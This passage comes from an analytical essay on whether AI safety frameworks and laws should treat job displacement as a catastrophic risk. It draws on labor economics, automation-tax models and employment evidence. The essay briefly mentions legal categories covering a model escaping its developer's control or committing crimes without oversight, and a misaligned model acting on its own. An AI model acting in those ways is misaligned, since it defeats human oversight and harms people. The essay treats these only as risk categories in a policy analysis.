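The severity calculation reaches $200 billion only by adding up twenty years of losses. In the first year, a worker on $60,000 can't lose more than $60,000 in pay, so even if all 1.2 million workers in the bad-times case earned nothing that year, they would lose $72 billion. Losing $200 billion within one year would take at least 3.3 million workers with no pay. Job loss would therefore need to affect nearly three times as many workers to pass the immediacy test as well as the severity test.

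A supporter of inclusion can argue from the other half of the criterion that the harm is irremediable, because the losses persist. American workers had unemployment insurance throughout the period that Davis and von Wachter studied, but the men they followed still lost more than a year's pay. In Pennsylvania, the higher death rates lasted for decades.

That is good evidence that the existing remedies were inadequate. But the criterion is whether feasible remedies exist, and a government can do more than the United States did in the 1980s. It can insure wages, pay for health care or support demand so that people find new jobs sooner. Sullivan and von Wachter point out that European workers often have universal health insurance and usually lose less income when they lose a job, which may help explain why the European results on mortality are mixed. If so, institutions can prevent some of the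 harm that follows job loss, but they can do nothing comparable for someone who has already died in a pandemic.

The best reply is that OpenAI does not always require proof that a harm is irremediable. It describes self-improvement as only a "potentially irremediable" risk. A supporter of including job loss could ask for the same allowance and argue that displacement might outpace any government's ability to respond, a case that a later section considers. But if displacement happens at the pace of past recessions, the fifth criterion excludes job loss, for a reason that has little to do with how much people suffer.

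### The single incident in law

Legal definitions set much lower thresholds than OpenAI's own framework, but job loss still falls outside them. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, its compliance document for laws such as California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53), includes the risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion of property damage or losses, "arising from a single incident".

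By the figures above, laying off about 12,000 workers in good economic times, or about 6,000 in bad times, would cost those workers a total of $1 billion. A single large bank could lay off that many people, so job loss is excluded for some reason other than the size of the harm.

Job loss fails to qualify largely because the harm must come from a "single incident". A cyberattack that destroyed $1 billion of property in an afternoon would clearly count. But suppose 3,000 accounting firms each let four people go over two years because a model has taken over their tasks. The 12,000 workers lose about $1 billion, but the losses come from 3,000 separate decisions, so there is no incident to report.

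Suppose one bank dismisses 12,000 clerks on the same morning. A supporter of inclusion could reasonably call that a single incident. It would still be hard to fit under the definition, because the clerks' future wages are not property in the ordinary sense.

SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk is another obstacle because it covers only certain kinds of event, such as help with weapons of mass destruction, serious crimes that a model commits without meaningful human oversight, and a model's escape from its developer's control. The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 required at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damages, and covered only weapons and autonomous conduct that would be criminal if a person did it. If an employer buys lawful software and then lays off clerks it no longer needs, the layoffs fit neither list, regardless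 of how quickly they happen.

There are practical reasons to write a law this way. An incident has a date, so a legislature can set a deadline for reporting it, and investigators can look for a root cause. A slow fall in bookkeepers' pay has many causes and no date from which to set a deadline. These are good reasons to leave job loss out of an incident-reporting rule, but weaker reasons to leave it out of regular reports, which are published whether or not an incident occurs.

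The EU Code of Practice is more open. According to a summary by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, a developer must assess the four named risks and also compile a list of other risks that could stem from its model and be systemic. In doing so, it has to consider whether a risk:

- grows with the model's capabilities and reach
- has a significant social or economic impact
- can spread at scale through the companies that build on the model
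- can materialize quickly, perhaps faster than anyone can mitigate it
- does damage that is difficult or impossible to reverse.

Job loss does well on the first three factors and less well on speed and reversibility. But a developer weighs these factors together, while OpenAI requires a risk to meet all five of its criteria. A slow harm with a large enough economic impact could therefore get onto the European list.

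A developer doesn't have to count job loss as a systemic risk, however, and the history of the Code suggests how it might argue against doing so. Early drafts counted violations of fundamental rights as a systemic risk. The drafters later moved them out of the core list, arguing that companies using a model in their own products should answer for those products' effects on people's rights. Human rights groups objected that this downgraded the issue. A developer could apply the drafters' argument to jobs, since an employer decides whether to lay someone off.

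### Were the criteria chosen for other reasons?

OpenAI's framework excludes job loss mainly because it requires harm to be immediate or irremediable, and partly because of doubts about measurement and novelty. The state laws exclude job loss because they limit the kinds of event they cover.

OpenAI's reason for the criteria doesn't depend on the debate over a jobs domain. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), which announced the current version, presents them as a way to find risks that the company should prepare for in advance. A company has to build safeguards beforehand against harms that are sudden or irreversible, while governments have time to watch and respond to harms that grow slowly and that they can treat. This reasoning applies equally to a pathogen, a power failure and a wave of layoffs.

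Other evidence suggests that OpenAI didn't design the criteria to keep job loss out. It drew on Meta's framework for them, and it counts economic damage as severe harm, which would be an odd choice for a company trying to exclude economic questions. It also demoted nuclear weapons, which shows that it will leave out a danger unrelated to its sales.

The criteria may also partly describe a list that OpenAI had chosen on other grounds, since it was already tracking weapons and cyberattacks before it published them. OpenAI also judges for itself whether a risk meets them. When it dropped persuasion in the same version of its framework, the blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found its argument unconvincing. It has also been more lenient with self-improvement than a strict reading of the criteria would allow. The criteria therefore leave the company plenty of discretion, though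 none of this shows that it had job loss in mind.

Any such list also reflects an earlier choice about what safety is for. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that the planning stage of risk management determines which kinds of impact an organization emphasizes. They contrast general standards, which define risk as the effect of uncertainty on an organization's objectives, with safety standards, which define it by the probability and severity of harm to people. Job loss easily fits the general definition, but under the safety definition the strongest case for including it would rest on the evidence on mortality rather than lost earnings.

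Speed and reversibility are sensible things to consider, and groups that don't sell AI models consider them too. The World Internet Conference experts use both, but only to choose between pre-release tests and long-term monitoring. OpenAI uses a similar distinction to decide whether to track a danger at all. The distinction is a good reason not to make releases depend on job loss, at least while displacement is slow enough for governments to respond. It is a much weaker reason to publish nothing, and OpenAI could make job loss a Research Category without changing any of the five criteria.

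## Is job loss a harm to prevent or a loss to compensate?

Many economists would reject a jobs domain before even considering OpenAI's five criteria. In their view, a firm that replaces workers with AI moves income from some people to others and usually increases total income, so a safety team has no special reason to test a model's effect on wages. The argument rests on a distinction economists use to decide when a government should interfere with a market.

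### Smoke and wages

An externality is an effect of someone's decision on people who had no say in it. Greenwald and Stiglitz (1986), in *Externalities in Economies with Imperfect Information and Incomplete Markets*, start from the standard distinction between technological and pecuniary externalities. A technological externality changes a person's well-being or a firm's profits directly, as when smoke from a factory makes the neighbors ill. A pecuniary externality affects people only through prices. If a second bakery opens on a street, the owner of the first may have to charge less for bread. The lower price leaves him worse off, even though he can still bake as much bread as before.

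Smoke is a standard reason to intervene because the factory's owner ignores the harm it does and so produces too much of it. The cheaper bread is different because the baker's customers save every dollar he loses on each loaf. Price changes therefore move money between people, and the gains and losses "net" out, as Greenwald and Stiglitz put it. This holds if the changes are small and prices correctly reflect what resources could earn elsewhere.

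Wages are prices too. If AI makes bookkeeping cheap, bookkeepers earn less, and firms and their customers pay less. A pathogen is more like the smoke, because the people it infects lose their health and nobody else gains it. On this argument, biological weapons are a harm to prevent and job loss is a question for tax policy.

### One hundred clerks

Economists often judge a change that has winners and losers by the compensation test, which Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed in 1939. In Kaldor's version, a change is an improvement if the winners could compensate the losers and still come out ahead. In Hicks's version, it is an improvement if the losers could not afford to pay the winners to give it up. A change can pass either version even if the losers receive nothing.

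Suppose a firm employs 100 clerks at $50,000 each and replaces them with AI that costs $1 million a year. The firm and its customers gain $4 million a year between them. The effect on society depends on what the clerks do next:

| What the clerks do | Firm and customers | Clerks | Society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find work at $35,000 | +$4 million | −$1.5 million | +$2.5 million |
| Stay idle for a year | +$4 million | −$5 million | −$1 million that year |

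If the clerks find work, the change passes the test easily, because the firm could pay them the whole $1.5 million and still keep $2.5 million. If they stay idle, the same paperwork gets done, but society spends $1 million on AI and the clerks produce nothing.

The change can be worthwhile even if society loses money in the first year. If the clerks are idle for a year and then start work at $35,000, society is $1 million behind, but it then gains $2.5 million a year and makes up the loss within five months. If the average gap between jobs is less than about eight and a half months, society comes out ahead even in the first year.

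The clerks themselves lose $5 million in the year they are idle and $1.5 million in every year after that, unless somebody compensates them.

The example also counts only money. It overstates the loss by leaving out the value of the clerks' free time, and understates it by leaving out the early deaths that Sullivan and von Wachter found among displaced men. An August 2023 Brookings commentary, *Unleashing possibilities, ignoring risks*, adds that people also get meaning and community from their jobs. Kaldor's test can include such losses if someone can say how much money would make up for them, but in practice economists usually count only wages.

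### Insurance that nobody sells

Greenwald and Stiglitz explain why pecuniary effects net out in order to show how rarely the conditions hold. Suppose a government introduces a small tax and uses payments to keep every household exactly as well off as before. Call the tax t and the money the government has left over R. If R rises, the government could share out the surplus and make everyone better off, so the economy must have been wasting something. Starting from no tax, the change in R is

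dR/dt = Π − B

Here Π is the change in firms' profits, and B is the change in what households must spend to stay equally well off. Both exclude the effects of ordinary price changes, which cancel out, and include only other effects, such as those of pollution. In the textbook economy, Π and B are both zero, so no small tax can help.

But when people can't insure themselves against future price changes, the effects of those changes are externalities, as pollution is. A young bookkeeper has spent years learning a skill that may lose much of its value. She would like to buy insurance that pays out if AI halves bookkeepers' wages, but no company sells it. Each firm that automates its bookkeeping makes that wage cut slightly more likely, and has no reason to consider the risk to her.

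Greenwald and Stiglitz think markets are incomplete, or information imperfect, in practically all economies. Lee and Zeckhauser (1982) had made a related case four years earlier in *Pecuniary Externalities Do Matter when Contingent Claims Markets are Incomplete*. An economist therefore can't dismiss displacement just by pointing out that the losses come through wages.

However, the result gives a safety team little guidance. It shows that some small tax or subsidy would almost always improve matters, but not which one, and in some economies it could be a subsidy for automation. The remedies are also much milder than a ban. In one of Greenwald and Stiglitz's examples, insured people take too little care on the road, so a tax on alcohol does some good. The government should raise the tax only until the lost value of drinking outweighs the benefit of fewer accidents.

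### Workers who can't borrow

In *Inefficient Automation*, Beraja and Zorzi (2024) apply this kind of reasoning to displaced workers. In their model, firms can automate some occupations but not others. When firms automate, pay in the affected occupations falls, and workers there slowly move to other occupations. They have to wait for an opening, some spend months without a job, and those who move permanently lose some productivity because their old skills don't carry over. Their income drops early on and later partly recovers.

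A worker in this position wants to borrow against the recovery but can't, so a dollar this year is worth far more to her than a dollar in five years. The firm discounts the future at the market interest rate, around 2% in the model, so it automates too fast and doesn't account for her income falling when she needs it most. Slower automation would give her more money while her income is low and somewhat reduce later output, a trade she would gladly accept but has no market in which to offer.

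In the basic version of the model, combining a tax on automation with a policy that affects how many workers change occupation makes displaced workers better off without making anyone else worse off. Even a government that didn't care about equality would want to do this.

Beraja and Zorzi then fit a richer version of the model to the US economy since 1980, when 56% of workers had routine jobs. In this version, people can't borrow, unemployment benefits replace 40% of earnings, and changing occupation lowers a worker's productivity by 18%. The best tax on investment in automation starts at about 5%, climbs to 6.5% or 7% over a decade and then fades to roughly zero by year 25. The tax lengthens automation's half-life, the time it takes to get halfway to its final level, from 16 years to 22.

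The total gain is small, at 0.20% of consumption. Displaced workers gain 0.80%, while other workers lose 0.19% and new generations lose 0.08%. Beraja and Zorzi's 2022 working paper reported a total gain of 4%, twenty times as much, so it matters which version of the paper a cited figure comes from.

The effect of AI could be smaller, because Beraja and Zorzi expect AI that works with language to affect skilled, better-paid people, who can borrow more easily. But it could be larger if AI spreads faster than industrial machinery did, because they found larger gains from a tax when the wage gap opened faster than it did in the US data.

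### Replacing people to save very little

The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo raise a different concern, "so-so" automation, which displaces many workers without raising productivity much. The Brookings commentary gives self-service checkouts and robotic customer support as examples. According to *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026), Acemoglu and Restrepo also argue that firms may be especially likely to automate tasks whose workers earn more than they could elsewhere. Automating those tasks eliminates the workers' extra pay and may add little output.

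Suppose the AI in the clerks example costs $4.5 million a year instead of $1 million. The firm still saves $500,000 a year by replacing the clerks, but if they move to jobs at $35,000, they lose a total of $1.5 million a year. Society is then $1 million a year worse off even though every clerk is working, and the firm's savings are too small to compensate them fully.

The firm and society reach different answers because the firm compares the AI's cost with the clerks' $5 million in wages, while society should compare it with the $3.5 million of work the clerks could do elsewhere. Replacing them is wasteful whenever the AI costs between those two amounts. In a textbook labor market this wouldn't happen, because the clerks would agree to stay for $40,000 each and the firm would keep them. But real employers seldom cut everyone's pay by a fifth, and most never find out what their staff would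 accept.

Taxes can make this worse. An American employer pays 7.65% in payroll tax on most wages, or $382,500 on the clerks' $5 million, and pays no such tax on software. It could spend $5.2 million on AI to replace them and still save money. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that payroll taxes also fund retirement and health programs, so displacement reduces the money for supporting workers just when more of them need it. In this case, the clerks' lost wages aren't fully offset by gains elsewhere, because part of the firm's saving is tax it no longer pays.

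This argument is stronger for mediocre automation than for frontier models. If a developer's strongest model does the clerks' work well for $1 million, there is no longer any waste, and the clerks' loss is again a matter of distribution. The argument applies better to a strong model while it is still expensive to run, or while firms buy it mainly to avoid payroll tax.

### Customers who lose their pay

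Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas describe another way automation can go too far, even when it is highly productive. Displaced workers spend less, and most of the lost sales fall on firms other than the one that laid them off.

In their model, N identical firms each choose what fraction of their workers to replace. Let w be the wage, s the saving from each automated task, and η the share of a displaced worker's income that a new job or public support replaces. Workers spend a share λ of their income on the industry's products. Each displaced worker then costs the industry

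ℓ = λ(1 − η)w

in sales, but the firm that replaced her bears only ℓ/N of this. Each further task is harder to automate than the last, at a rate k. In the ordinary case, where firms would automate some tasks but not all of them even if they cooperated, they exceed the level that would be best for their combined profits by

ℓ(1 − 1/N)/k

Suppose ten firms in an industry pay each clerk $50,000. Under the paper's illustrative values, AI costs 30% of the wage, workers spend half their income in the industry, and those who are replaced recover 30% of the income they lose. Each replacement saves the firm $35,000 before integration costs and cuts the industry's sales by $17,500, of which the firm loses $1,750. The firms automate 1.9 times as much as they would if they acted together. They do so even though they can all foresee the lost sales, because automating is each firm's best choice whatever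 the others do.

The mechanism is coherent, but the figures are illustrations, not estimates. In the basic model, owners spend nothing in the industry and AI doesn't increase output. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas relax both assumptions and excess automation still occurs, although its size depends on the numbers used. A central bank or a government could also replace some of the lost demand by cutting interest rates or spending more.

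They conclude that only a tax on automated tasks fully corrects the problem, and that a universal basic income would not, because everyone receives it whether or not their employer automates. But their formula also allows for compensation. If public support replaced all of a displaced worker's lost income, η would equal 1 and ℓ would be zero. Similarly, Beraja and Zorzi's case for a tax disappears if the government can completely lift displaced workers' borrowing limits. In both models, automation is excessive partly because compensation is incomplete.

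### What displaced workers receive

The losses that Davis and von Wachter measured suggest that compensation is usually very incomplete. Beraja and Zorzi use Trade Adjustment Assistance, a former US program for workers displaced by foreign competition, to show how far public spending falls short.

By one estimate, a government would have to pay $19,116 to the average displaced worker, or about $1.1 trillion in all, to help displaced workers as much as an automation tax would. Congress budgeted $551 million for Trade Adjustment Assistance in 2022. Spending that much every year would have a present value of $27.6 billion, about a fortieth of the amount needed.

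The distributional argument treats displacement as a matter for compensation, and the most damaging reply is that the compensation mostly doesn't arrive. According to the Brookings commentary, AI's benefits and costs often fall on different communities, so gains in one place don't offset losses in another.

Greenwald and Stiglitz add a practical reason for the shortfall. To compensate the losers, a government would need to know who they are and how much each has lost, but the standard compensation test assumes that it can make the right payments. They consider this one of the most telling criticisms of the test. A clerk whom a firm lays off on the day it buys the software is easier to identify than a graduate whom no firm ever hires or a bookkeeper whose hourly rate drifts down for ten years.

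Even so, unpaid compensation doesn't show that blocking the technology is right. If the firm in the original example never buys its $1 million AI, the clerks keep $1.5 million a year, and everyone else goes without $4 million. A government that blocked the purchase because it couldn't persuade voters to pay the clerks $1.5 million would be imposing a larger, less visible cost. Someone who thinks the clerks' claim is strong enough could still accept that trade-off, but that is a judgment about fairness, which the compensation test can't settle.

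### The closest instrument

Objectors can accept every market failure described so far and still oppose a jobs domain because of the targeting principle, which holds that a government should correct a market failure with the policy that acts most directly on it. Less direct policies do less good and cause side effects. Trade economists apply the same reasoning to tariffs. Ossa and Redding (2026), in *The Economics of Tariffs*, accept that tariffs can redistribute income from the winners of trade to the losers, but note that other policies can do this more efficiently.

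Applied to displacement, the principle suggests remedies like these:

| Market failure | Instrument close to it |
|---|---|
| Workers can't insure against the automation of their occupation | Public wage insurance |
| Workers can't borrow between jobs | Loans or larger unemployment benefits |
| Employers pay payroll tax on people but not on software | A payroll tax that also covers AI, or lower taxes on wages |
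| Firms replace well-paid workers for small savings | A wage subsidy or a tax on AI use |
| Rivals bear the cost of lost customers | A tax on automated tasks |

*Taxing Artificial Intelligence* applies the same logic to the choice of what to tax. A tax on profits would be poorly targeted, because profitable firms don't necessarily replace anyone. A tax on companies' use of AI would be better targeted, because use is what displaces workers. Beraja and Zorzi suggest measures aimed at employers, such as compulsory severance pay or higher payroll taxes for firms that automate and lay people off.

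AI developers control none of these instruments. A pre-release test acts at least one step earlier, by affecting whether buyers get a product that some will use to replace staff and others will use for something else.

### Could the instrument be a model test?

Robot taxes offer a way to check this, because economists have calculated how high one should be. In *Robots, Trade, and Luddism*, Costinot and Werning (2022) consider a government that wants to redistribute income but has limited ways to do so. If it could pay each person a separate amount based on their circumstances, the right tax on robots would be zero. The government would let firms use as many robots as they liked and directly compensate the people who lost out.

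Real governments tax income without knowing what each person's skills are worth. High income taxes discourage work, so it can help to narrow the gap between wages before taxing them. A robot tax does this if robots widen the gap. When a government redesigns the income tax at the same time so that nobody's position in the distribution gets worse, the best robot tax is roughly the sum, over groups of earners, of

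marginal tax rate × (group's earnings ÷ spending on robots) × ε/(1 + ε) × effect of robots on the wage gap

where ε measures how much people change their work when their pay changes. Costinot and Werning use Acemoglu and Restrepo's estimates of how robots affected American wages from 1990 to 2007. Their main result is a tax of 4.28%, with a range of 3.78% to 6.42%. Costinot and Werning's 2018 draft had a range of 1% to 3.7%, which MIT News repeated when the paper came out. In that article, Dizikes (2022), in *Should we tax robots?*, quotes Werning's verdict that people who want a steep tax are "qualitatively right, but quantitatively off".

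The original firm would still replace its clerks under a tax of this size, because its AI would cost only $1.043 million instead of $1 million. But if the AI cost $4.8 million, the tax would raise the price to just over $5 million, and the firm would keep the clerks. A small tax on use therefore prevents some of the most wasteful replacements without preventing the valuable ones.

It wouldn't stop all of the waste. In the example, stopping all of it would take a tax of about 43%, enough to raise the price of a $3.5 million system to $5 million. Costinot and Werning assume competitive wages, so their estimate leaves out the problem that Acemoglu and Restrepo describe. But even a 43% tax would let the firm buy the $1 million AI, a purchase that benefits society. Gating the model would prevent that purchase along with the wasteful ones.

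Costinot and Werning themselves invoke the targeting principle, arguing that a government that can tax firms and households separately should tax only firms, because firms' demand for labor sets wages. A company that uses an AI model instead of a bookkeeper would then pay the tax, while a family that uses the same model to manage its budget would not. Withholding the model would affect both the family and the company.

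The 2018 draft also shows that if a government can tax the firms that use a new technology, and sets that tax well, improvements in the technology never reduce welfare, even when they hurt low-paid workers most. Concern about inequality then provides no new reason to tax innovation. Holding back a more capable model also restrains innovation, so under these conditions a safety team that did so because of the model's effect on wages could lower welfare but not raise it.

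The obvious weakness in applying this result is that no government has a well-designed tax on AI use. Costinot and Werning's 2022 version looks at a related problem, in which the income tax is stuck at the wrong level and the government can adjust only a tax on machines. The best machine tax then depends heavily on how much the government values redistribution, ranging from a tax of about 126% if it cares only about the worst-off to a subsidy of about 11% if it has no interest in redistribution. But the benefits are far smaller than those of reforming the income tax. So even when the government can't use the policy that most directly addresses the problem, restricting machines is a poor substitute, although a large tax can be the right choice for someone who places a high value on equality.

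Other models do support drastic limits. In *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (2026), firms settle on an automation level of 0.526, while the paper's policy index is highest at zero automation. That result depends on how the index weights gains and losses, so a reader who weighted them differently could reject it.

Capability thresholds also differ from the best tax in that they require more protection as models improve. In Costinot and Werning's simplified economy, the best tax on machines falls as the machines improve, even though inequality rises. This is because the tax should reflect the effect of one more machine on wages, which shrinks even as the total effect grows. If AI mainly reduced the pay of well-paid professionals and so narrowed the wage gap, the best policy under the same formula would be a subsidy.

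*Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) comes closest to giving capability a role. In its model, a government should start taxing AI when people who do cognitive work begin to consider switching to manual jobs, which may happen once AI can replace them across enough tasks. This is a kind of threshold that depends on capability, but crossing it triggers a tax, and the direct sign is a change in what workers want to do, which a government would look for in wages and job applications.

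A developer's tests could still help a government anticipate that point. If a lab found that its new model could do most of a bookkeeper's work for a few dollars a day, a finance ministry could begin drafting a tax or a wage-insurance scheme before the change appeared in employment figures. That would also ease the problem Greenwald and Stiglitz identified, since the ministry would have an early idea of which occupations might need compensation. Reporting or tracking would be enough for this, and the developer could release the model in the meantime.

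## Can a model be tested for a harm that depends on what employers do?

A finance ministry can use a developer's tests in this way only if a model's ability to do a job helps predict what will happen to the people who do it. A critic can object that it doesn't. A developer can test whether a model reconciles invoices correctly, but no test of the model will show whether a firm then lets its bookkeeper go. On this view, displacement isn't a property of a model, so even a developer that worried about unemployment would have nothing to measure.

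### From a test score to a lost job

Several steps separate the capability from the lost job. A firm has to adopt the model, and it may not if its accounts contain private client data or are stored in old software that the model can't reach. Using the model also has to save the firm enough money. The developer sets part of the cost, but the firm also pays someone to check the model's entries, and a firm that pays its bookkeeper $15,000 has much less to save than one that pays $60,000.

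The firm then has to reorganize. A bookkeeper who finishes in half the time may spend her afternoons chasing late payments. If bookkeeping becomes cheaper, small businesses may order monthly reports they used to do without. Labor law affects whether a fall in work leads to layoffs, shorter working weeks or fewer vacancies.

Some arithmetic with invented figures shows how much these steps matter. Let a be the share of bookkeeping done at firms that adopt the model, s the share of hours those firms actually save, and g the growth in the amount of bookkeeping that customers buy. The hours of human work still needed, as a share of the original total, are

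(1 + g)(1 − a × s)

Suppose the model could save 60% of the hours in any firm that made full use of it, and two countries get access on the same day:

| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Work at firms that adopt (a) | 80% | 40% |
| Hours those firms save (s) | 60% | 30% |
| Growth in demand (g) | 5% | 20% |
| Change in hours of human work | −45% | +6% |

The developer's test score is the same in both countries. It gives an upper limit for s and no information about a or g.

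Even in Country A, employers may not lay anyone off. If a tenth of the remaining bookkeepers retire or leave each year and firms replace none of them, hours fall by 45% in just under six years. The harm then falls on young people who never get a first job.

The gap between capability and use is large. Wan, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Evaluations of Language Models*, had a language model play the part of a worker, break each task in an official US list into steps, and estimate how much time a chatbot would save on each step. By these estimates, a chatbot could save at least a quarter of the time on at least half of the tasks in 47% of occupations. But Anthropic's published data on its Claude models showed little or no use for 79% of the tasks with savings that large. Besides physical work, the main obstacles were privacy and proprietary computer systems.

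These estimates come from simulated workers, and people may use another company's chatbot for the tasks they rarely use Claude for. The study also leaves out AI agents, which can operate some of the software a chatbot can't. Still, Wan and colleagues make the same point as the critic, that time savings on a task don't guarantee higher productivity or displacement.

Their work also weakens the claim that there is nothing to measure. They built test questions for all 1,016 occupations in the official list, and they put the cost of the questions they used to evaluate models at under $1,000. So a developer can cheaply measure how well a model answers questions about each occupation, but it lacks a reliable way to infer economic disruption from the results.

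### Do countries really differ?

Countries start with different mixes of jobs. In OpenAI's mapping of European employment, Germany, Greece and Italy have larger shares of workers in occupations with high automation potential, while Luxembourg, Sweden and the Netherlands have more in occupations that may grow with AI. According to the European Training Foundation's *AI and the job market*, strong labor protections and talks between employers and unions help countries steer AI toward better jobs.

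The evidence on what has actually happened to employment is mixed. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen used US payroll records and found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the most AI-exposed occupations had fallen by 16%, in relative terms, since ChatGPT's release. Kauhanen and Rouvinen (2026), in *AI Has Not Impacted the Youth Labor Market in Finland*, repeated the analysis on Finnish records covering more than a million workers a month and found no such decline. After they allowed for shocks to individual firms, young people's employment in exposed jobs had, if anything, grown relative to the least exposed jobs.

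In Finland, 37% of employed people used generative AI at work in 2025. Kauhanen and Rouvinen suggest that structural and policy factors probably protected young workers, but a comparison of occupations within Finland can't isolate the effect of Finnish institutions.

Results from the rest of the Nordic region are mixed. Researchers at NTNU, a Norwegian university, found no statistically significant effect on young workers, although Norway had the highest workplace use of generative AI in Europe. Örebro University's *Generative AI is making it harder for young people* (2026) reports that young people in Sweden are finding it harder to get jobs in AI-related fields, while older workers' employment is rising. It links the overall fall in job advertisements mainly to a weaker economy.

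*Across the Atlantic* (Bagnoli, Bouquet and colleagues, 2026) complicates the idea that the same technology has opposite effects in different places. The study used online résumé data to compare large firms in the United States and the European Union. After controlling for shocks to each firm, it found that junior employment in jobs exposed to the technology had fallen by similar amounts in both. Reported differences between countries may therefore partly reflect which firms and records researchers use.

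*AI and jobs* (del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025) describes the other study, in which Humlum and Vestergaard linked surveys of about 25,000 workers at 7,000 Danish workplaces to official employment records. They too saw young people's employment fall in exposed occupations, but workplaces that had adopted chatbots didn't account for the fall. If the same is true in the United States, the American decline may have little to do with AI, and there is no contrast with Finland to explain.

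Nobody has yet shown a clear case of one model producing opposite results in two countries. The Finnish and transatlantic data also stop in autumn 2025, before the much stronger models of 2026. But the disagreement helps the critic, because economists with complete payroll records and three years of hindsight can't agree on how many jobs have been lost to AI, and a developer with a test score and a few weeks before release knows far less.

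### Other dangers need outsiders too

If dependence on outside actors were enough to exclude a danger, the existing domains would be excluded too. An AI model can't infect anyone by itself. In OpenAI's biological threat model, a novice still has to obtain materials, get the laboratory work right and release the pathogen, and public health services have to fail to contain it.

In *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor apply this reasoning to AI misuse in general. One of their examples is phishing, in which a criminal sends an email that tricks the reader into opening a harmful link. The email may look like an ordinary message about a deadline. The harmful part is the web page behind the link, which the model never sees, so the only way a model could reliably avoid writing phishing emails is to refuse to write any emails.

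They make a similar argument about biology. Most questions a would-be bioterrorist asks are about biology in general, so a model that could never help one would have to refuse all bioengineering requests. They allow only a few exceptions, such as sexual images of children, which are harmful whatever anyone does with them.

A critic who opposes a jobs domain because the harm depends on what employers do has to explain why the same argument doesn't count against testing for biological weapons, where the harm depends on what attackers do. This comparison has less force against Narayanan and Kapoor, who doubt that developers can make models safe against misuse by changing the models. But their account of biology is out of date. They described laboratory work as the hard part that information alone doesn't solve, and OpenAI has since given GPT-6 Astra a High rating after testing it on laboratory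 troubleshooting. The attacker's skill still makes a large difference, but the model now affects more of the steps involved.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI Safety Is Not a Model Property*, still want developers to test models, so that people get early warning of what a model enables and can prepare defenses elsewhere, such as better email scanners. For bookkeeping, developers would measure what a new model can do and report it to the labor ministry. Cullen (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replied that developers should sometimes intervene in the model and sometimes in how people use it, and that blanket rules don't help. That position is sensible, and it leaves job loss to be judged on its own features.

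### A rare attacker and an average employer

Biological risk depends on the most dangerous user, while displacement depends on typical users. If a model gives each of a million people a one-in-a-million chance of carrying out an attack, the chance of at least one attack is about 63%. If each of a million firms has a one-in-a-million chance of replacing its bookkeeper, the expected loss is one job.

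OpenAI tests model versions that almost never refuse, with the best available supporting software, to approximate what a determined attacker could get out of the model. That makes sense when one attacker is enough to cause the harm. If a developer used the same method to test for effects on jobs, the results would show what the best-equipped firm could automate but exaggerate what most firms will.

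A common way to estimate exposure is to assume that AI has a list of abilities and ask which tasks they cover. By that method, AI saves a restaurant host 80% to 100% of the time spent taking reservations. Wan and colleagues went through the task step by step and found a saving of at most 25%, because a chatbot with no connection to the booking system can't update the waiting list. Across all the occupations compared, the simpler method put 69% at or above an exposure level that 47% reached under their own method.

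But a harm that depends on the average behavior of many employers is easier to study in one respect, because developers can check their forecasts against events. Thousands of firms decide every month whether to hire bookkeepers, so a developer that predicted a sharp fall in bookkeepers' hours could find out within a few years whether it was right. Major biological attacks are too rare for developers to check many forecasts this way.

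Another difference is that displacement usually involves no misuse. OpenAI plans its safeguards around two main ways a model could cause severe harm: a malicious user exploits it, or a misaligned model acts by itself. An accountant who asks a model to reconcile invoices fits neither case, and she is using the product as intended. In the phishing case, someone is still committing a crime, and a scanner can look for the harmful link. When an employer buys lawful software and then needs fewer staff, there may be nothing to block at any step.

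This matters more than the presence of outside actors. A developer can still measure the capability, but no longer has the usual reason to respond by changing the model.

Attribution is also harder. The South Korean employment figures showed how difficult it is to separate AI's effect on hiring from other causes, and rival models make it more difficult. If firms can already buy five models that close monthly accounts, a sixth may score very well and cause almost no additional displacement. For this reason, Narayanan and Kapoor recommend assessing the risk that each release adds. The same problem arises with cyberattacks, but investigators can sometimes trace an attack to a particular tool.

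Developers have some influence over how soon AI displaces workers. *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (2026), an economic model of rapid AI adoption, counts frontier safety frameworks among the policies that could slow displacement, because safety testing delays release. The effect would probably be small if testing takes weeks and firms take years to reorganize, but larger if a new AI model could take over work almost as soon as firms bought it.

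### Three layers of evaluation

A framework doesn't have to assess everything with one test. Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues (2023), in *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, a Google DeepMind paper, divide evaluation into three layers. Capability tests look at the AI system by itself. Human interaction studies look at what happens when people use it. Systemic impact studies look at its effects on society, the economy and the environment, and the paper names the labor market as an example. Applied to biology and bookkeeping, the layers might look like this:

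| Layer | A biological question | A bookkeeping question | Who is best placed to study it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Can the model find the error in a lab protocol? | Can it close a small firm's monthly accounts? | The model's developer |
| Human interaction | Does a novice succeed in a real laboratory with its help? | Do bookkeepers save time after checking its work? | Companies that build products on the model |
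| Systemic impact | Do attacks become more likely or more deadly? | Do firms employ fewer bookkeepers? | Often governments and other third parties |

Weidinger and colleagues regard capability tests as necessary but insufficient for any risk, so job loss is not unusual in requiring other evaluations too. They also argue that the layers of evaluation need not be done in order. Before a release, economists can study how firms responded to similar technology, and afterwards they can study the developer's usage data.

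The layers don't determine how strong the response should be. Weidinger and colleagues want organizations to be able to delay a release or suspend a product already in use. Suspending a model used for bookkeeping makes little sense, because firms that had reorganized around it would suddenly be unable to do their accounts, and many of their former bookkeepers would have moved on.

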